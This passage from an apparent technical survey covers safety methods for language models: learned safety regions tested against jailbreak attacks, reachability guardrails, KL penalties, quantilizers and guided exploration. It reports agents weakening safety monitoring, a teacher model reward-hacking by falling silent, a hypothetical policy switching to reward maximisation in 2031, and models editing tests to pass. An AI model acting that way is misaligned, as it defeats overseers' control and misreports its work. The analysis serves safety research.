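CoCoRL computes its safe region as the convex hull of safe demonstrations. This is impractical with thousands of dimensions, so SaP learns its region from both safe and unsafe examples. Training pushes each safe example inside all the facets by a margin and each unsafe example outside at least one. SaP therefore doesn't need every demonstration to be safe, but it loses CoCoRL's guarantee. Its region can extend into areas with no examples. CoCoRL's proof about mixtures also doesn't apply, because SaP's features describe a particular piece of text rather than a policy's average behavior.

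For the main experiment, the team attacked three small models with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They trained SaP on answers to 80% of the prompts from the three most effective attacks on each model. If an answer was harmful, they labeled every token's representation as unsafe, even in harmless phrases such as "Here is".

SaP corrects the model while it writes. Before each new token, it looks for the nearest representation h that satisfies all the facets:

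minimize ‖h − h₀‖₁ subject to φₖ · f(h) ≤ ξₖ for every k,

where h₀ is the original representation and the distance is the sum of the absolute changes. Suppose there are just two numbers, (3, 1), and one facet requires the first plus twice the second to be at most 4. The current total is 5. Lowering the second number by 0.5 is enough, whereas the first would have to fall by 1, so the correction gives (3, 0.5). In practice, SaP approximates the solution with 100 small adjustments, and the model then picks its next token from the corrected representation.

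The table shows the average attack success rate across nine types and the success rate of the adaptive attack, which the team never used for training. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| Model | All attacks: before | After | Adaptive attack: before | After | MMLU: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% | 0.3% | 60% | 2% | 45.8% | 45.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% | 3.3% | 100% | 14% | 63.4% | 63.3% |
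| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% | 100% | 100% | 52.7% | 52.7% |

On Qwen2, SaP reduced the success rate of every attack to below 1.5%, except for the adaptive attack, whose success rate it did not lower. The learned region therefore transfers to many new attacks, but not all.

SaP must also have classified many ordinary exam questions as unsafe, because Ministral's exam score fell to 28.5% when Chen and colleagues had it reply "Sorry" whenever SaP detected unsafe text. Exam scores were unchanged under the gentler correction because it left most of the answers intact. Chen and colleagues also report that SaP often made Ministral incoherent under attack. Incoherent answers are seldom harmful, so some of the improvement may come from useless answers.

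On Llama2, an ordinary neural network classified test examples more accurately than SaP (97% against 91%) but worked much worse for guiding corrections. One strong attack still succeeded 27% of the time with the neural network, compared with 0.4% with SaP. Flat boundaries seem to help with finding a way back to safe text, which is a different problem from classifying existing text.

In a separate test, the team trained SaP on 330,000 sentences from BeaverTails, a dataset with safe and unsafe labels in 14 categories of harm. Although they withheld the categories, some facets specialized, with one responding mainly to bullying and another to kidnapping.

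*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate region for each category. With better features, two facets were enough for 12 of the 14 categories on a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, with accuracies of about 95% to 99%. The paper tested only classification, without any attacks. Even an accurate classifier can raise many false alarms when harm is rare. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier is right 98% of the time on both harmful and harmless answers, about 20 of every 21 alarms are false.

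### Guardrails that predict consequences

SaP judges what a text contains, but an agent's action may cause harm several steps later, and refusing to act can itself be harmful. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that stops steering a car that is approaching an obstacle.

ReGuard is a guardrail based on reachability analysis, like the safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues, but it works from text descriptions of the situation. For a shopping agent with a $50 budget, the safety margin is $50 minus the cart total. ReGuard is a fine-tuned model with a billion parameters, and it uses a simulator to learn the safety value of each possible action.

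In a simulated driving task with text descriptions, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77% of runs when it did all the steering, compared with 40% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 85% for a version of ReGuard with access to the exact state. ReGuard also raised the success rates of three other models when it intervened only at dangerous moments. A conventional guardrail that could only stop the car had fewer failures because stopping ended the simulation, but it did not help the car reach the goal.

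ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover. It flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which it could not prevent a failure. The shopping result is also weak evidence. ReGuard stayed within the budget from seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the model it was built from, but GPT-4o also managed seven without any training for the task.

This guardrail does not learn from human records, so it avoids their flaws, but somebody has to define failure and build a simulator that reproduces it. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many agent tasks lack reliable simulators. The effects of a misleading email to a customer, for example, are much harder to simulate than a budget.

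### What people never did

Where there is no simulator, records of people doing the same work are a limited source of permissions for software. People and software can do different things, so an action's absence from the records doesn't clearly show that it is forbidden.

Suppose a company has N = 10,000 recordings of staff handling customer accounts, and nobody in them exports the whole customer database. Let p be the share of recordings in which staff would have exported it if they were allowed to. In Scobee and Sastry's model, the recordings are (1 − p)⁻ᴺ times as probable with a ban as without one. If p is one in 1,000, the factor is about 22,000, which is strong evidence for a ban. If p is one in a million, because staff have no use for the whole database, the factor is 1.01, which is too weak to infer a ban. But an agent asked to find patterns in complaints may have a use for the whole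 database.

The reverse error, forbidding harmless behavior, is just as likely. An agent can read 2,000 files in a minute or compare every invoice with every contract. No employee works like this, so a rule that permits only behavior found in the human data would forbid it, even though it may be harmless and the main reason for using an agent.

Actions that people did take can also become dangerous when an agent takes them faster. If a clerk issues a refund every five minutes and a supervisor checks the account every hour, at most 12 wrong refunds can go out before the check. An agent that issues one every second can send 3,600. The permission was safe partly because the clerk was slow, just as a limit learned from a heavy cart depends on the cart's stopping distance.

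Records also often omit who authorized an action. An administrator may switch off a monitoring program during maintenance after a manager approves it by phone. The log shows only the command, so a method that learns from it may permit anyone doing maintenance to switch off monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

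Describing actions by their effects solves part of the problem. If the features are money spent, data sent outside the company and irreversible changes, reading 2,000 files looks the same as reading one, while exporting the database to an outside address stands out. But as with CoCoRL's features, the designer has to think of every effect that matters, including whether monitoring is still running.

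The remaining gaps need new labels. An agent could collect them much as DAgger does, by asking a person before doing anything unlike the recorded work and using each answer as a label. This works only if the agent recognizes that the action is new and the person understands what it will do. Someone who approves hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them, which would make the approvals as unreliable as the original records.

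## Limiting how far a language model moves from its reference model

Developers of language models have long trained a model on human text and demonstrations, then improved it with reinforcement learning while penalizing it for moving away from its starting point, the *reference model*. This limit is simpler than those that need labels to sort acceptable human records from unacceptable ones or a simulator to predict consequences. The penalty treats all of the reference model's behaviors alike, so developers don't have to decide which ones are rules.

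### The penalized objective

For a given prompt, let r(y) be the reward for an output y. It may come from a network trained on people's preferences or from a program that checks answers. Training uses the KL-penalized objective from offline reinforcement learning, with r in place of the estimated values and the reference model π_ref in place of the behavior policy:

maximize (average r under π) − w × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

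where w is again the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few steps. The probabilities must add up to 1, so attach a multiplier λ to that condition and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − w × (ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/w) / Z,

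where Z is again the normalizing constant. The solution multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the probability of every correct answer is multiplied by the same factor, whatever the penalty's weight. As with pretraining on marked text, the model therefore keeps habits that the reward doesn't measure, such as rambling. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends thinking of this training as matching a target distribution. Many policies earn the full reward, and as the weight shrinks, the penalty selects the one that answers like the reference model with its wrong answers removed.

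### Support without zeros

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a KL penalty rules out any output to which the reference model gives zero probability. But a language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, because it computes each probability by exponentiating a score and dividing by the total. Every string is therefore in the model's support, so a strict support constraint would exclude nothing.

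When the weight w is small, even a small reward advantage can overcome a message's very low probability under the reference model. If the reference model gives the tokens of a 50-token harmful message an average probability of 10% each, the whole message has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. A reward advantage of about 115w offsets this low probability, which is 11.5 when w = 0.1 but only 0.115 when w = 0.001.

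*Euston* (2026) used a penalty weight of 0.001 to train a model to judge mathematical statements, with a reward of 1 or 0. At that weight, the formula would allow training to multiply the odds of a rewarded output over an unrewarded one by e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴. Training stops long before that point for reasons other than the penalty. *Euston* calls the weight low and cites it as a reason for testing whether the model kept its general abilities.

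### Average and pointwise limits

KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small while one rare output becomes common. Suppose the reference model produces a certain output once in a million times, and the trained policy produces it 10% of the time while keeping the other outputs in proportion. In nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, the divergence is

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.000001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999999) ≈ 1.15 − 0.09 = 1.06.

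A pointwise limit instead caps the ratio for every output:

π(y) ≤ C × π_ref(y) for every y.

With C = 100, the same output can appear at most 1 time in 10,000. A policy that meets this cap can still have a divergence of up to ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, so the cap allows more movement overall but much less on any single rare output.

Capping each output's probability at C times its probability under the reference model also limits harms that nobody has listed. For any measure of harm c(y) that is never negative, the model's expected harm is at most C times the reference model's. One way to meet the cap with C = 100 is to sample 100 outputs from the reference model and keep the one with the highest reward. Each output has only 100 chances to appear, so its probability can rise at most a hundredfold.

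The cap has to apply to whole outputs, because a policy that may double the probability of each token can multiply the probability of a 20-token string by 2²⁰, about a million.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, published in 2016, has a built-in pointwise limit. It ranks the possible actions by estimated reward, keeps the top fraction q of a base distribution, and samples from that fraction in proportion to the base probabilities. An action's probability therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/q.

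The table compares this with the KL penalty for a customer-service model. The reward model wrongly gives a high score to a reply that promises a refund the company doesn't offer.

| Reply | Reference | Estimated reward | KL, w = 1 | KL, w = 0.5 | Top 10% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 90% | 1 | 68% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct, short | 9.9% | 2 | 20% | 3% | 99% | 90% |
| False promise | 0.1% | 6 | 11% | 93% | 1% | 10% |

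The 10% quantilizer does very well partly because the short replies make up almost exactly the top tenth. With q = 50%, about 80% of the quantilizer's replies would still be long. But even a badly chosen q has a predictable worst case, whereas halving the KL weight raised false promises from 11% to 93%.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives the cost bound. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most 100 times. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the bound for a designer who leaves some costs out of the reward. If demonstrators incur an average hidden cost of at most k, then

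(quantilizer's true performance) ≥ (its average listed reward) − k/q.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee when this is all the designer knows. The hidden harm could come entirely from whichever action the strategy has favored most relative to the demonstrators, so the safest strategy makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is among the demonstrators. If a strategy takes an action that demonstrators never take, there is no limit to the harm it could cause.

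This guarantee fails if the reward can also omit large benefits. A very helpful action may then offset a very harmful one in the demonstrator's average, and a quantilizer might drop the helpful one. Carey shows that only exact imitation has a guarantee when the omitted harms and benefits have no limit.

A quantilizer's safety also depends on the base distribution. If the reference model makes the false promise in 5% of its replies, a 10% quantilizer makes it in half of them. Quantilization assumes, as the forum post *When to use quantilization* states, that teachers may forget to mention some failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves, and raw web text doesn't meet this assumption.

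Repeated decisions also weaken the bound. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% six times in a row can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by a million. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions with an efficient algorithm, but assumes that costs are independent.

Carey tested quantilizers on three games with recordings of people playing and deliberately faulty rewards, such as rewarding a one-legged robot for leaning forward. In all three games, reinforcement learning exploited the fault and did worse than the quantilizers. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in the robot game, at q = 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theory gave a guarantee. These quantilizers were networks trained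 to imitate the best recordings, so imitation errors may have outweighed the gains from selecting those recordings.

### Situations nobody has demonstrated

The penalty measures distance from the reference model, which is only an imitation of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that differences between the model and the people it imitates matter most in new situations.

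Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people. Training a model to predict text does little to prevent such errors, because it penalizes the model heavily for giving a low probability to something people do, but only slightly for giving a small probability to something they never do.

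Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives shorter ones more weight. Its data might contain no messages dated 2031, for example. One explanation of that data is that people behave as they always have. Another is that they behave this way until 2031 and then do whatever maximizes the reward. Both fit the data equally well, so the predictor can give the first more weight only because it is shorter.

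If the additional clause takes 20 bits to write, the second explanation keeps at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the first one's weight. A policy that switches to maximizing reward in 2031 therefore diverges from the predictor by a total of at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it goes on maximizing reward.

More data makes some events familiar, but it barely helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

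The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. No computer can run the ideal predictor, and a neural network might give these strange explanations far less weight than the ideal predictor does. The danger also depends on whether getting near-maximal reward is harmful, as it would be if an agent could do so only by taking control of its own reward.

In their experiment, the language model Mixtral-8x7B played a student, and a trained version of the same model played the teacher. Another model scored how positive the sentiment of each student reply was, and that score was the teacher's reward. The team gave the teacher a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation instead of a penalty, because the fixed penalties they tried either stopped the teacher from learning or had no effect once it found a high-reward strategy.

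With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the scorer rated as neutral (0.5), and the short turns left room for many more rewards. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, the reference model itself predicted silence, so continuing used almost none. In longer conversations with the same budget, the share of empty replies was as high or higher. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat teacher and 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat teacher.

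This is good evidence that a limit on total divergence can allow a lasting change in behavior, but weaker evidence that imperfect imitation caused the change. A limit of ten nats allows a model to always do something that its reference model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that real teachers fall silent even that often, but they did not measure it. If teachers do, a reference model that imitated them perfectly would have allowed the same result. The experiment also didn't test the part of the theory about unprecedented events.

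Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference model with a more pessimistic imitator that asks for help. It keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns.

| | Corridor A | Corridor B | Shortcut | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Model 2 | 91% | 8% | 1% | – |
| Model 3 | 83% | 12% | 5% | – |
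| Pessimistic imitator | 83% | 8% | 0% | 9% |

If one of the three models is right, the imitator never overstates the probability of an action. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is therefore within the same divergence of the real porter, and it gives zero probability to any action the porter never takes. In an unfamiliar building, the models would disagree more and the cart would ask for help more often, but the probability of asking falls toward zero over time.

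Nobody knows how to compute this imitator at scale. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend a small ensemble of models where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might not include the right model. The proposal also protects only against things that demonstrators never do, so a pessimistic imitator of web text would still permit insults and fraud.

### Rewards with rare, huge errors

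Even if a model imitates people perfectly, the reward can still contain errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as true value plus error. How much the KL penalty helps depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. The error is *heavy-tailed* if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose an error larger than t occurs in a share t⁻³ of the reference model's outputs. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 10, with a divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs gets the same gain with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. By producing ever rarer and larger errors, a policy can reach any average reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Its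 true value stays close to the reference model's because the two almost always behave the same way.

If the share of outputs instead falls exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, the same gain requires about 10 nats at either threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty makes the best policy's true value grow without limit when error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit.

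A bounded reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure, so that failure can't happen when a program marks each answer 1 or 0. Bounding can still do harm, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of a stock-trading agent whose real gains and losses are heavy-tailed. If the designer clips them, the agent has no more reason to avoid a huge loss than a moderate one.

Their measurements suggest that the reward models of the time did not have this problem. The reward model Starling 7B gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The team also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would move the language model 13.35 nats from its reference model and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

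These results cover two reward models and a limited search. They also don't explain why training too hard on a reward model lowers true quality, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023, even though light-tailed errors should be manageable. Kwa and colleagues' explanation is that error and true value are not independent, so the outputs the reward model overrates are often bad ones. If so, light-tailed errors are enough to make the penalty fail, and heavy tails are only the most extreme case.

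### A penalty on the ratio itself

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use a stricter penalty, the chi-squared divergence. Apart from constants, it averages the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's own outputs, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. In the one-in-a-million example, where the KL divergence was 1.06 nats, the average ratio rises from 1 to about 10,000.

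The method, χPO, combines both penalties and changes one line of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common way to train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It replaces the logarithm of the ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm.

With a bounded reward, both penalties cap how much the best policy can multiply any output's probability, but the caps differ greatly. If the reward has range R, the cap is exp(R/w) under a KL penalty and 1 + R/w under the combined penalty. The table shows both for R = 1.

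| Weight w | KL penalty | Combined penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 11 |
| 0.01 | about 3 × 10⁴³ | 101 |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³⁴ | 1,001 |

The same weight can be stricter in one method than in another, so a fair comparison has to let each method use its best weight. Huang and colleagues do this in an example. In one version, the reference model gives a safe reply, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare replies, worth 1 and 0, each appear 0.5% of the time, and the other replies are worth nothing. A set of 100 preference pairs has about a 13% chance of including neither rare reply, and the learner may then mix up their values.

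With w = 0.1, the KL-penalized policy gives the worthless rare reply 60% of the time and earns 0.20 on average, less than the reference model's 0.26. With the combined penalty at the same weight, the policy gives that reply 3% of the time and earns 0.47. The KL-penalized policy would earn 0.42 with the best KL weight, about 0.22. The remaining gap is modest here, but Huang and colleagues show that the KL method needs exponentially more data to close it.

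With n preference pairs, χPO is guaranteed to fall short of any chosen policy by at most a constant times √(C/n), where C is that policy's average probability ratio to the reference model. It can therefore compete with any policy that the data covers well, even when the data covers others badly. The guarantee requires preferences to follow a standard formula and the model class to contain the ideal policy. The constant grows exponentially with the range of the reward, and the best weight depends on quantities that the engineer doesn't know.

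The chi-squared penalty also protects against many heavy-tailed errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy can raise the average error by at most the error's standard deviation under the reference model times the square root of (average ratio − 1). In the t⁻³ example, producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of outputs would raise the average ratio to about 100,000. The protection disappears only if the error's standard deviation is infinite.

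A strict limit restricts rare good outputs as much as rare bad ones. If the reference model finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, and training can make an output at most 11 times as likely, the trained model will find one at most about once in 900 attempts. This may be acceptable in a customer-service model, but it would defeat the purpose of training a model to solve hard problems.

### Training without the penalty

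In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty, but some published methods have since weakened or dropped it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes dropping the penalty as common practice and says that doing so led to neither over-optimization nor instability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) adjusts the penalty's strength by subject and finds that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools, sets the penalty's weight to zero. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because the reference model didn't fit in memory alongside the model being trained.

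By November 2026, *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) could use, as its representative method, a version of the widely used training algorithm GRPO with no penalty for moving away from the reference model. Other papers keep a very small penalty. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the penalty a weight of 0.001 on tasks where a program can check the answers, and uses no penalty in its main results on other tasks.

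Checkable rewards partly explain this shift because they are bounded and harder to exploit than a model of human preferences. But the reports' evidence for the change is mainly training stability and test scores, which don't show whether the penalty was also preventing rare harmful behavior.

Some evidence supports keeping a distance penalty. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without one got worse during training when the only reward came at the end of each output. However, that penalty measured distance from the policy that had generated the latest batch of data, and the models were trained from scratch. The result therefore supports making small policy updates but isn't evidence for staying close to human behavior.

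Other findings suggest that the usual penalty was ineffective anyway. *ARMOR* (2026) continued training models at the stage where over-optimization begins, and the penalty kept training stable only when it was so strong that the model barely changed. *ARMOR* attributes this to the form of KL divergence used, which penalizes outputs that are unlikely under the reference model but not the loss of outputs that are likely under it. For example, a model that keeps just one of ten equally common ways to solve a problem has a divergence of only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats.

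*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a similar weakness in training that rewards an answer for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers. The model can earn this reward with the smallest penalty by changing only the few tokens of the final answer and leaving the reasoning alone, because the penalty adds up over every token that changes. Comparing penalties doesn't prove that training always has this effect, but the argument matches the silent teacher, whose KL penalty was also concentrated in a few places.

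Even without a penalty, *clipping* removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one round. But it compares the model with its previous version, so the changes compound. At 20% per round, a token's probability could rise from one in a million to near certainty in 76 rounds.

Sampling is a stronger limit in practice. The model learns only from outputs it produces, and it has less than a 10% chance of producing a one-in-a-million output in 100,000 attempts. It could still produce one by chance, and a single rewarded success makes the next one more likely.

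A model that learns from its own outputs also tends to stay near its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning favors those with a small KL divergence from the original model. Models trained this way forgot less than models trained on fixed examples. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the difference to training on the model's own recent outputs, not to the KL penalty.

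This tendency protects earlier abilities, but the closest policy that earns the reward isn't necessarily a safe one. Suppose that in every 1,000 attempts at a hard programming task, a reference model solves it honestly once and passes by editing the tests 10 times. If the checker accepts both, the closest policy that always passes edits the tests 91% of the time.

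## Using human and teacher solutions to guide language model exploration

A method that a language model never tries can't earn a reward, so reinforcement learning can't make it more common. Written solutions can lead the model to its first success, much as recorded demonstrations can lead a robot to its first reward.

*Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards* uses a program as the judge. The program compares a final answer with the known one, or runs code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, often eight. Answer i then gets an *advantage*

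Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average reward of the group),

which some versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. If two of the eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.

If all eight attempts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a success rate of one in 1,000, this happens 99.2% of the time. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, solved fewer than half of the problems in a common training set even with 32 attempts at each. Rewarding more varied token choices made the model's output increasingly random and helped it solve hardly any more problems. Adding easier problems to training made things worse, because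 the model improved on those and stalled on the hard ones.

### Starting partway through a solution

POPE, short for privileged on-policy exploration, gives the model the beginning of a correct solution as a hint.

1. For each hard problem, the developers take a correct solution, such as one written by a person, and cut it off at several evenly spaced points.
2. The original model tries to continue from each cut. The developers keep the shortest beginning from which it reaches the right answer at least once. If none works, they use a random beginning shorter than a quarter of the solution.
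3. They train the model with GRPO on an equal mix of problems with the hint and the same problems without it.

The model is trained only on the tokens it writes itself, so it never learns to reproduce the hint. Training doesn't phase out the hints, but half of the practice and all of the tests have none.

Qu and colleagues think the skill carries over because the model often goes back over earlier steps as it reasons, so it learns to succeed from points that it could also reach on its own. To check this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to the hint. It then solved more of the problems with hints but fewer of those without.

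The main experiments used 256 problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. The table gives success rates (%) on these problems and on HMMT 2025, a student mathematics tournament.

| Training | Hard problems: 1 attempt | 16 attempts | HMMT: 1 attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 29.1 | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 | 63.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 15.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 | 67.5 |
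| Cloning the full solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 24.5 | 48.1 |
| Cloning hints plus the model's own endings | 5.1 | 24.5 | 30.1 | 50.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 60.1 |
| The same with hints | 14.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 | 70.4 |

The model was trained on the hard problems, so the tournament is the better test of general skill. There too, hints taken from the human solutions helped, while cloning the full solutions left the model worse than before. Qu and colleagues say that human solutions follow a different style of reasoning, and that imitating them disrupts the model's own. With reinforcement learning after cloning, the model solved almost no more hard problems than with reinforcement learning alone.

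*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) also conditions the model on the beginnings of outside solutions and compares this method with LUFFY, a different approach.

### Mixing in a teacher's solutions

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, which groups one solution by a stronger model, the teacher, with seven of the learner's own. Each solution's advantage is its reward (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the average reward of all eight. If only the teacher's solution is right, its advantage is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. If six of the learner's solutions are also right, the teacher's advantage falls to 0.125, and if all seven are right, it is zero. The learner therefore imitates the teacher less on a problem as it gets more of its own solutions right.

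Apart from a normalizing constant, each update seeks to increase

Σ (teacher's tokens) f(π/π_T) × A + Σ (learner's tokens) clip(π/π_old) × A,

where A is the advantage of the answer containing the token, π is the learner's probability for the token, π_T is the teacher's, and π_old is that of the learner's version that wrote the answer. Clipping limits how far one update can move. The ratio π/π_T is an *importance weight*, which corrects for the fact that the teacher picks tokens with different frequencies than the learner would.

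In practice, Yan and colleagues set π_T to 1, partly because the two models divide text into tokens differently. The ratio is then just the learner's own probability, so it no longer makes that correction. A teacher's token that the learner gives a probability of 0.9 also has 90 times as much influence on the update as one it gives 0.01, so the learner mostly learns from tokens it was already likely to write.

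The function f(x) = x/(x + 0.1) counteracts this. A token's influence becomes 0.1π/(π + 0.1)², which is about 0.08 for the rare token and 0.09 for the common one. Without f, the method learned quickly at first but ended up no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 45,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests and on three tests in other subjects, including graduate-level science.

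| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Best earlier method on mathematics | 43.7 | 45.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Cloning only | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with a cloning term | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY, longer training | 50.4 | 61.8 |

The paper's headline gain of 6.4 points in mathematics is over earlier methods that used other training data. Against reinforcement learning on the same problems, the gain is 4.6 points in mathematics and only half a point in other subjects. Longer training raised the score in other subjects, but the comparison did not include a longer run of ordinary reinforcement learning. The clearest evidence for LUFFY comes from training a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, on hard problems, where ordinary reinforcement learning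 collapsed to zero reward while LUFFY improved steadily.

Neither experiment tested solutions with mistakes. Yan and colleagues removed the teacher's wrong answers before training, and the human solutions in POPE were correct. Both methods still offer some protection against mistakes. A wrong solution in LUFFY's group would earn a reward of 0, so its advantage could never be positive, and POPE favors beginnings that have led to a right answer. Neither method would protect against a solution that gets the right answer by bad means.

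### What repeated attempts can show

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do. Most of the evidence comes from *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.001, pass@1 is 0.1%, but pass@1,024 is 64%. Researchers usually estimate pass@k from n attempts with c successes by calculating the chance that k attempts chosen at random from the n include at least one success. This chance is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

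Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a test has two problems and the starting model solves each 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

A high pass@k shows that a model can succeed within k attempts, but a pass@k of zero doesn't show that success is impossible. After 256 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2% (at 95% confidence). For example, the original model failed each of Qu and colleagues' hard problems 128 times, but solved 7.4% of them in 16 new attempts. Letting k grow without limit doesn't help either. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that pass@k then becomes the share of tasks with a nonzero chance of success. A language model gives every string a nonzero probability, so that share is always 100% if a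 correct answer fits within the length limit.

Guessing is another problem. Many of these studies use the AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would have a 64% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, and would almost always solve it in 8,192. Since training makes a model's answers less varied, some of the coverage it loses at large k may have been lucky guesses.

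### Whether training adds new abilities

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared starting models with their trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at 128 attempts. One trained model's answers were also ones its starting model was likely to write. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training stays within the starting model's abilities.

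They read the reasoning behind rare successes to check whether the models were guessing. Of the hardest AIME problems that the starting model solved, five of six had at least one sound solution, compared with four of six for the trained model. The same crossover appeared in programming, where guessing rarely passes the tests. They also tried a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, which left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so staying close to the reference model did not preserve its range of solutions.

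In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues argued instead that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. They used a KL penalty but periodically reset the reference model so that the policy could keep changing. Wu, Xuan and colleagues then examined the ProRL models question by question in a critique, *The Invisible Leash?* (2025). Four of its eight authors had also worked on *ProRL*.

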